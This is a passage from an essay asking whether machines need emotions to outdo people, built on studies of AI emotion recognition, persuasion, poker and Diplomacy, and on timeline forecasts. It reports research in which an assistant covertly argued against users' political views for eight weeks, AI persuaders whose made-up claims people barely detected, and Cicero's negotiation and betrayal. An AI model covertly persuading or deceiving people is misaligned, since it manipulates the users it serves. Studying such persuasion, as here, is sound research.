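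Part of the gap probably comes from a shortage of suitable information and training. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) reports that people judge social scenes partly from where bodies are in three dimensions and which way they face. Many vision networks represent this information poorly, and most of them predicted people's judgements better once the researchers supplied it. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) describes another remedy, which was to retrain four video networks on 49,484 human judgements of which social videos resemble each other, changing fewer than 2% of the parameters. If such small changes help, the networks' lack of feelings is a less likely explanation for the gap.

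People and AI models are more evenly matched at reading emotion from voices and gestures. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared people with three of Google's Gemini models on short recordings of acted emotions. People recognised 77% of the gestures, and the best model, Gemini Pro 2, recognised 71%. From tone of voice alone, people scored 45% and the model 47%, which was not a significant difference, but the overall scores hide a bias.

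| Recordings | People | Gemini Pro 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gestures, positive emotions | 76% | 85% |
| Gestures, negative emotions | 77% | 59% |
| Voices, positive emotions | 45% | 53% |
| Voices, negative emotions | 46% | 44% |

The model was better than people at recognising positive emotions from gestures, and much worse at recognising negative ones. The Gemini models often mistook fear for shame and sadness for disgust. None of the three models recognised hurt. They mistook it for surprise or unfriendliness, and the oldest model sometimes mistook it for happiness. Such mistakes are especially serious on a hospital ward, because patients who need attention are seldom cheerful. But these Gemini models were already old when the study appeared in September 2026. Piterman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4o beat the average person at identifying feelings from photographs of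 eyes.

Models also have trouble working out what people in a video are trying to do. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) reports this for 27 models that take both pictures and text. The researchers asked seven models simpler questions to check whether they had failed to see the details that mattered. Six of them answered between 70% and 86% of these questions correctly, at least 32 points more than they scored on the questions that depended on the same details. The models often saw the relevant object and still drew the wrong conclusion. For instance, when asked about a surfer's orientation, some answered with the wave instead of the shore.

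### Whose answer is right?

These studies mostly score a model by whether it agrees with people. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, stress that nobody can reliably infer a person's true feelings from a picture, so the "correct" label is usually what other people thought the person felt. Those people can be wrong in predictable ways. In a 1976 experiment they cite, observers who watched the same infant's reaction tended to call it anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

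A model can learn the human habit of judging character from faces. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, GPT-4o chose between faces based on how competent or trustworthy the person was supposed to be. It picked the face that people would expect in 88% of trials for competence and 73% for trustworthiness. When the faces differed only slightly in how trustworthy they looked, its choices were no better than chance. GPT-4o had learned this snap judgement fairly well, although how trustworthy a face looks is poor evidence of whether the person can be trusted.

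This makes it hard to prove that a machine reads people better than people do, since a model that detected what every human rater had missed would lose points for it. The test of the nurse and the monitoring program avoids this problem because a patient's decline doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. Researchers could do something similar for feelings by asking people in private what they felt or recording what they did next, although people sometimes misreport their own feelings.

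### From recognising a feeling to responding to it

A person who recognises distress may still respond to it badly. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, built a test called FACET that scores recognition and response separately. It has 480 items in both English and Chinese. Some have a fixed answer, such as naming what a character feels or judging how serious a crisis is. Others ask the model to reply in an emotional conversation. Judges compared these replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the judges' preferences into Elo ratings. The table gives the English results.

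| Model | Questions with fixed answers | Conversation (Elo) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1,079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 1,080 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1,089 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1,263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 1,164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 1,150 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 891 |

The correlation between the two scores is −0.08, and −0.25 in the Chinese results, which with only nine models shows no clear relationship. If both scores measured one underlying ability, models that scored high on one would tend to score high on the other.

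One conversation shows that a model can identify an emotional problem without responding to it naturally. A woman had prepared a candlelit dinner for her anniversary. Her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao asked her whether something had felt stuck in her chest while she forced a smile through the meal, and mentioned the hurtful contrast with the colleague's wife. GPT-5 sympathised briefly, then listed ways to communicate with her husband, as if she had asked for a solution. In English, GPT-5 ranked last for natural expression but second for helping people to regulate their emotions, so a reply that sounds stiff may still be useful.

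All the models did poorly on questions about feelings that people hide, and none got more than 38% of the English ones right. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying why, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior felt wronged, but the expected answer was dislike or dissatisfaction.

All nine models came out in 2025 and have since had successors, so their individual scores are out of date. At least one related skill has improved greatly, since GPT-6 Astra makes almost no mistakes about false beliefs, even without written reasoning. FACET also ranks models only against each other, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better. The difference between perceiving and responding may last longer than the scores. *From Vision to Interaction* (2026), published in November, describes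 a simulated world in which models see a social scene through a character's eyes and can speak, move and gesture. The models were better at perceiving the situation than at intervening in it, and had particular trouble judging distances between people, adapting their actions and coordinating a group.

The models that Schlegel and colleagues tested chose good responses from a list. Producing a good response while the situation changes, as when comforting a friend, is evidently harder.

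### Empathy, with and without a label

People often rate machines' written replies above humans' when they don't know who wrote them. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 medical questions that doctors had already answered on a public internet forum. Health professionals, who didn't know which answers came from the chatbot, rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'. The doctors were busy volunteers, though, and would probably have seemed kinder if they'd had more time. Their answers averaged about 50 words, while the chatbot's averaged more than 200.

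Length also mattered in a larger set of experiments on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate partners they had just chatted with, without telling them whether the partner was a person or a machine. People found the model Claude Opus 4.6 more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than professional charity fundraisers. In a related experiment, the researchers made AI models write as briefly and slowly as a person. People then felt about seven points less understood on a 100-point scale, but thought their partner was more human.

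People's reactions to a message also depend on who they believe wrote it. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) gave everyone AI-written replies but told some people that a human had written theirs. Those people found the replies more empathetic and supportive than the others did. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI's messages made people feel more heard than messages from humans did, but labeling the messages as AI-written reduced this effect.

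Since the words were the same, the label must have changed what people thought went into writing them, rather than how well they fitted the situation. Part of the comfort in a kind message comes from knowing that somebody took the trouble to write it, and that comfort is missing when the writer could answer a million people at once. This result is the best evidence for the part of premise 4 about wanting the feeling itself.

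The label has a different effect on arguments. In experiments described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing political view, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought AI had written the message. Perhaps they were less likely to suspect a machine of wanting to win. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. People can still object to campaigns using AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, describe "AI penalties" in how people in the United States and Britain judge campaigns that use it to contact them.

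### Persuading strangers

Persuasion is the fairest of the three contests, because nobody has to decide what the right answer was. Hackenburg and colleagues ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, a participant rated how far they agreed with a position on British policy, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. The partner was either an AI model or a person with an incentive to try hard, since the best persuaders could win £1,000.

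The human side included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions. The debaters chose their topics and had about eight paid hours to research them. Another group had come through a four-round tournament that started with 1,154 people. The table shows how far each group moved people's agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI models moved it.

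| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

An average could hide a few exceptional people, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect. None was clearly larger than the AI's. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

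The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour training sessions. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any stage of their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The gap between the AI and the coached debaters closed only when the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

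So the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information, and there was no sign that it understood the other person's feelings better. The result still counts against premise 4. In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI led them by six points. If emotional skill gave people an edge that machines can't match, it should have shown up in these conversations.

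A defender of the premise could answer that feelings don't decide what someone thinks of a policy and have more to do with giving to charity. In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence over a neutral chat, and the AI raised it by 21. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves in practice, yet people also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions.

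When the researchers contacted people again, usually ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 past conversations, but they had to type to strangers, without the face and voice they would use on a doorstep.

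Political advertisements are easier for language models to outperform. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive.

### Eight weeks of hints

All these conversations had an obvious purpose, and the researchers paid people to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant to test less obvious persuasion. They gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. Then, for eight weeks, some people's assistant secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when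 the subject fitted the conversation. Others used an ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive chat about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hints changed the vote on a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the conversation changed it by 21 points.

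The hints were rare. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers had added features to bring up economic topics. We can estimate the effect on those it did reach. Being in the persuasion group raised the chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points, so

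$$\text{effect on those reached} \approx \frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. The hints were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that the models persuade through the volume of what they say.

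A friend or colleague who wanted to change someone's mind over eight weeks would wait for a good moment and mention something that mattered to that person. The experiment shows that a machine's success in a long, open argument doesn't carry over to a passing remark, but it didn't test whether people would do better. The assistant's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company that trained a model for covert persuasion might achieve more. But participants noticed even the mild version. They rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

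### Bluffing and bargaining

The Edge essay rests its case on cunning and deception, and poker offers a direct test of both. A good player has to bet on weak hands often enough that opponents can't safely fold whenever she bets. How often can be worked out without any nerve. Suppose that the pot holds *P*, the player bets *B*, and a fraction *f* of her bets are bluffs. An opponent who calls wins *P* + *B* if she is bluffing and loses *B* if she isn't. Calling and folding are equally good for him when

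$$f(P + B) - (1 - f)B = 0, \qquad f = \frac{B}{P + 2B}.$$

If the pot is $100 and she bets $100, she should be bluffing a third of the time. If she bluffs more often, he gains by always calling, and if she bluffs less often, he gains by always folding.

Real poker has too many situations for a formula to cover, but a program can learn how often to bluff by playing against itself. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm reported that their program Pluribus had played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against professionals, five at a time, and won by a statistically significant margin. Each professional had won more than $1 million at the game. Pluribus played without any fear of being caught bluffing, and it isn't obvious how fear would have improved its play.

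In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, make promises and then all move at once, so anyone can betray an ally. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It used the board and the other players' messages to predict what they would do, chose its own moves, and wrote messages to match its plan. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

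Both results are old, and they count more strongly against premise 4 because systems far weaker than today's achieved them. But both games have fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a union negotiator has to work with the same employer next year. Pluribus's opponents also played on computers, so neither side could read the other's face or notice shaking hands, as card players can at a real table.

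A machine's lack of feeling can even help it persuade people. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons why AI might persuade better than people do, including that it can draft many replies and choose the best, never tires of a conversation and has no reputation to protect. Hirano similarly complained that she couldn't discourage the table-tennis robot.

### Trust, shared risk and presence

A machine therefore doesn't need emotions to win contests over what people believe, give or bet, at least through a screen and against strangers, so Premise 4 is false as a general rule. Its defenders can reply that these contests leave out what people really compete on. For example, a patient takes a nurse's advice because he knows her, she would answer for a mistake, and she is standing next to him.

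Some evidence supports the part about knowing her. Hackenburg and colleagues note that all their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and that messages between friends can be unusually effective. They don't expect the AI's lead over strangers to extend automatically to people an audience already trusts. Machines can become familiar too, but familiarity alone did little to make Velez and colleagues' assistant more persuasive. People who had trusted it beforehand were swayed slightly more than those who hadn't, and the difference could have been due to chance.

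The evidence that physical presence matters is weaker than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But video is not the same as being in the room, where a person can hold a patient's hand or see that he has stopped eating. Nobody in these experiments competed face to face, so they can't show how large that advantage is.

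It is reasonable to think that advice is more believable from someone who will suffer if it is wrong, but none of the experiments tested this. A machine with no reputation to lose can't offer that assurance itself, though the organisation using it can. Passengers trust an unfamiliar pilot partly because a crash would cost the airline heavily, and a hospital could be just as liable for its software as for its nurses.

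Where these advantages exist, they come from the nurse's history with the patient and her position in the hospital. They don't depend on her judging his feelings more accurately than a machine could. A machine wouldn't gain these advantages by acquiring feelings of its own, because the patient couldn't tell that it had feelings.

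## Whether "hard to copy" means "not soon"

How long engineers take to copy a faculty depends on how difficult it is, meaning how much work it requires, and on how fast the work goes. So even if a machine did need the nurse's emotional faculty, and engineers found it very hard to copy, the wait might not be long, contrary to premise 5.

METR's time horizons for software tasks show how much the pace matters. If the horizon is now *h* hours, doubles every *d* months and has to reach *H* hours, then

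$$\text{wait} = d \times \log_2 \frac{H}{h}.$$

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching that would take about 6.2 doublings (log₂(2,000/27)).

Estimates of the doubling time have kept changing. METR first put it at seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 135 days for that year. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had assumed 5.5 months but switched in April to 4 or 4.5. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months.

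| Doubling time | Date when the horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate) | July 2030 |
| 5.5 months (Kokotajlo and colleagues, before April 2026) | September 2029 |
| 135 days (Greenblatt, for 2025) | March 2029 |
| 3.6 months (Kinniment and colleagues) | October 2028 |

The task is equally hard in every row, but the dates are 21 months apart. A list of tasks that are hard for machines, such as Moravec's, doesn't include how fast machines are improving, so it can't be used to predict a date.

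Anyone who infers "not soon" from "hard to copy" therefore has to assume that the pace of progress is known, that machines must copy the human mechanism, and that nobody will find a new, easier method. The poker and persuasion results contradict the second assumption. In 2025, several writers argued carefully for a long wait, and each argument depends on at least one of these assumptions.

### Single thoughts and long chains

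Rafael Harth's February 2025 LessWrong post, *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, divides intelligence into roughly two components. The first is having a good single thought, and the second is sequential reasoning, in which a person builds one thought on another and keeps judging which are worth pursuing. The model was meant to explain why, in Harth's view, many people were wrong to expect AI to go from the level of a dull person to Einstein's almost at once, an expectation they based on how little human brains differ. Language models had become good at single thoughts much sooner than at sequential reasoning, which Harth expected to be especially hard to train where there is no right answer to check against.

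This argument is almost the opposite of the popular claim about intuition, because it treats fast judgement as easy for machines and slow thinking as hard. It therefore doesn't support the view that people will keep their lead in fast judgement.

Sequential reasoning has since improved faster than quick answers have, and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 required a great deal of it. But mathematics has a ground truth, so the harder half of Harth's argument is still open. METR's newest tests give that half some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

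### A method that nobody has found

Byrnes, who divides the brain into a learning part and an innate part, doesn't think language models will ever reach general intelligence. His example of general intelligence in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) is that people can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars of revenue a year with no help from any other kind of intelligence. He expects language models will never manage this, no matter what training or software is added to them.

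He thinks they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and offers the human cortex as proof that one exists. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building it fit into a small genome. Yet this one design let humans learn farming, physics and rocketry, none of which evolution prepared them for. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the units work, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

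Byrnes puts general AI "probably 5–25 years" away (2030 to 2050, counting from 2025), but admits that nobody really knows. He also expects it to arrive suddenly. He thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, researchers might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence, and that one consumer graphics card might be enough to train it.

Byrnes argued that a much better learning method could exist even though nobody had found it, because a problem can stay unsolved for a long time and still have an elegant solution. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. The proof doesn't weaken his argument, but it does weaken his prediction that language models would help to find the new method only as ordinary research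 tools do. If models can help settle a problem that old, they may also shorten the search for a better learning method.

Readers of the essay objected that language models are the main reason many people expect general AI soon, so if these models stall, there is little reason to expect a replacement within ten years. Neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the cortex's method. Another reader replied that experiments on the scale of a human brain have only just become affordable. A training run of about 3 × 10²³ operations, which is within Erdil's range for the first 30 years of a person's life, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030.

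In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeats the same account with what he calls minor updates. If he is right, engineers could go on failing to match human judgement for years and then, with little warning, match all of it within months, because a machine that learns the way the cortex does could presumably learn to read faces as people do. We could then infer very little about when this will happen from how far today's models fall short.

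### Learning from too little data

*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, an essay from 2025, is much more confident. It puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within seven years at well below 0.1%. The essay defines AGI as a system that matches people in how little data it needs to learn, how reliable it is, how well it adapts to new problems and how original its ideas are. If a person can solve a problem with no training examples, AGI must be able to as well. The author argues that current models learn from data far too inefficiently to qualify, and that making them bigger won't fix that.

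The essay also lists predictions that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within about five years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Companies had promised driverless cars everywhere long before. Driving is the most relevant example for intuition because it requires split-second judgements. When a reader cited crash data showing that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers, the author answered that a parked car is perfectly safe too. Waymo operated only in selected areas, with people available to help remotely.

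These are fair points about 2025, but the essay's conclusion depends heavily on how it defines AGI. A machine that needs a thousand times as much data as a person can still do a job better if the data exist, as with the old personnel files that no recruiter could read in a lifetime. So the essay could be right about AGI in its own sense and still be a poor guide to when machines will outcompete people.

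The author also proposed a test in the discussion below the essay. A language model would count as having a novel idea if it could read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs when told to. OpenAI's model very nearly did this within a year, when it produced its hundreds of manuscripts. ARC-AGI-3 also weakens the essay's claim about unfamiliar problems, since GPT-6 Astra learned the games in fewer moves than the median person. The claim about training has held up better, because models still need far more text than a child hears.

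Even that gap may not be permanent. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate between the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, Demski points to the BabyLM Challenge, whose entrants train language models on about as much text as a person learns from. By changing the models' design a little and training on the same text more times, they reached roughly the level of GPT-2. That is far below a teenager's level, but GPT-2 needed far more text to reach it.

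Demski argues more broadly that companies change their methods when the old ones stop working. They added human feedback to plain text prediction in 2022, and training on checkable problems in 2024. Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies expecting this to continue until machines are truly creative. Past success can't fully justify that expectation, but premise 5 needs the opposite assumption, that the changes will now stop, which has even less support. At the time, Demski himself complained that models' proofs of new theorems usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot.

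Some readers who shared the essay's doubts about language models still thought 0.1% was far too low. Forecasts made at those odds should be wrong about once in a thousand times. Seven years before the essay appeared, language models could barely write a coherent paragraph.

### A lost bet

Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical models of ideal learning agents, was another sceptic. In 2025 he suspected that much of the recent progress was an illusion, because models had been trained too closely on the benchmarks. He thought METR's measurements would show this before horizons reached eight hours. He also had a bet about AI progress with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it to be fast.

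Wyeth conceded the bet in 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 got a score that surprised him, even though he had spent a couple of months expecting to lose. The money went to charity. In *Cole Wyeth's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, Wyeth (2024) wrote that he now considered very short timelines more likely than not, though he still thought the wait could be long. He had underestimated how far written reasoning would take models, and had doubted that reinforcement learning would work so well with the same kind of network. He also wondered whether optimism had biased him, because he had hoped that the companies would fail.

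One person's change of mind proves little about the date, but his is worth more than most because he had said in advance what evidence would count against him. His error was also common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. The general public and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics underestimated it most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Amodei's prediction about code fits that pattern fairly well at the leading laboratories, where AI now writes most of the code.

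### How solid is the 3.6-month figure?

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' computing budgets, but it hadn't slowed by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the study's skilled participants at coding and optimisation, and were improving on tasks that are harder to score.

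The rate at which METR's time horizons grow is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

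Some doublings may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The dates in the table are calculated as if all doublings were equal, and they rely on extrapolating far beyond the longest horizons that anyone has measured.

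The trend may also not apply to all kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much in other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection, based on how AI performs in everyday work at OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks, he estimates that the best models in September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times the length OpenAI's own data showed (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length Google's showed (about 9 minutes).

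Some of the difference may come from tasks that nobody could have completed. Anthropic, which may be ahead, has also published much less of this kind of data. But nursing on a ward is more like everyday work than like a benchmark. If time horizons shrink this much when the work gets messy, machines will take longer to match a nurse than METR's chart suggests.

### Forecasts for 2027

The shortest well-known timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the company could hire the best researchers in the world. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top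 experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main reason was a study of one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR. AI probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up research on AI, the doubling time can keep shrinking, and any forecast that assumes a fixed pace will give too late a date. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

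The forecasters openly admit how badly their model did. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer. In August, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that using time horizons to predict when coding will be automated has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough, or whether any would be. They deserve credit for responding to evidence, but because they change their forecasts so often, their current dates may not last.

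METR's trend and these forecasts don't measure emotional or real-time skill. A programming task doesn't get worse while the model thinks, and it doesn't involve reading anyone's face. The forecast of AI that beats experts at virtually everything includes negotiators and managers, but the figures behind it are about research and programming. It extends to emotional judgement only if AI systems that can do research quickly teach machines the remaining skills. Those systems might well find better learning methods, but they would still have to wait for a patient's illness to run its course to learn the outcome.

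One of the forecasting methods extrapolates "research taste", a kind of intuition about which experiments are worth running. The forecasters think AI may already match a median researcher at it. METR's staff might disagree, since they found no use for the evaluations that models designed. The emotional tests described earlier can't show how fast such abilities improve, because each was a single snapshot and they used different models and different questions.

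### Four checkable forecasts

The claim that machines will not quickly match human intuition can't be proved wrong until someone attaches dates to it. Each row below gives a forecast that someone who believes the claim should be willing to make.

| What is at issue | Forecast | The forecast fails if | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response speed | No general-purpose AI will read feelings in live conversation as well as people do when both have one second to answer | The AI is at least as accurate as the median of 100 people on 500 unpublished clips | End of 2027 |
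| Learning speed | No AI will get to know a stranger's expressions from as few examples as people need | The AI needs ten labelled clips or fewer to reach the accuracy that the median person reaches after ten | End of 2028 |
| Arrival time | No monitoring program will notice decline on a ward better than experienced nurses do | With the same number of alarms, the program catches at least ten percentage points more of the declines | End of 2030 |
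| Competition with people | No AI will out-bargain professional negotiators over a month of video calls with people who know what it is | The AI earns more on average than the professionals do | End of 2028 |

The tests of conversation and of strangers should score answers against what the person in the clip privately reported feeling, not what observers thought. The clips of strangers also contain cues that are often misleading, which ARC-AGI-3 lacks. The month of bargaining gives both sides a reputation to protect, so a bluff that works once may lose the bluffer a later deal.

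The ward test needs the most care. The program should get cameras and microphones but none of the nurses' notes, so that it has to do its own noticing. Its alarms should stay sealed during the trial. When a nurse's alarm leads to treatment and the patient recovers, doctors who don't know who raised the alarm should decide whether he had been declining. If nurses catch 60% of declines and the program catches 70%, a trial in which each side watched different patients would need about

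$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

declines on each side, for the same two risks of error as in the hiring example. Watching the same patients would usually require fewer. A few large hospitals could collect that many, but they would have to install the equipment and persuade patients to accept it.

The forecast about response speed looks the most likely to fail, because an older Gemini model already matched people at recognising acted emotions from tone of voice. If no hospital runs the ward trial before 2031, the ward forecast should count as untested rather than as evidence that the nurse does better.
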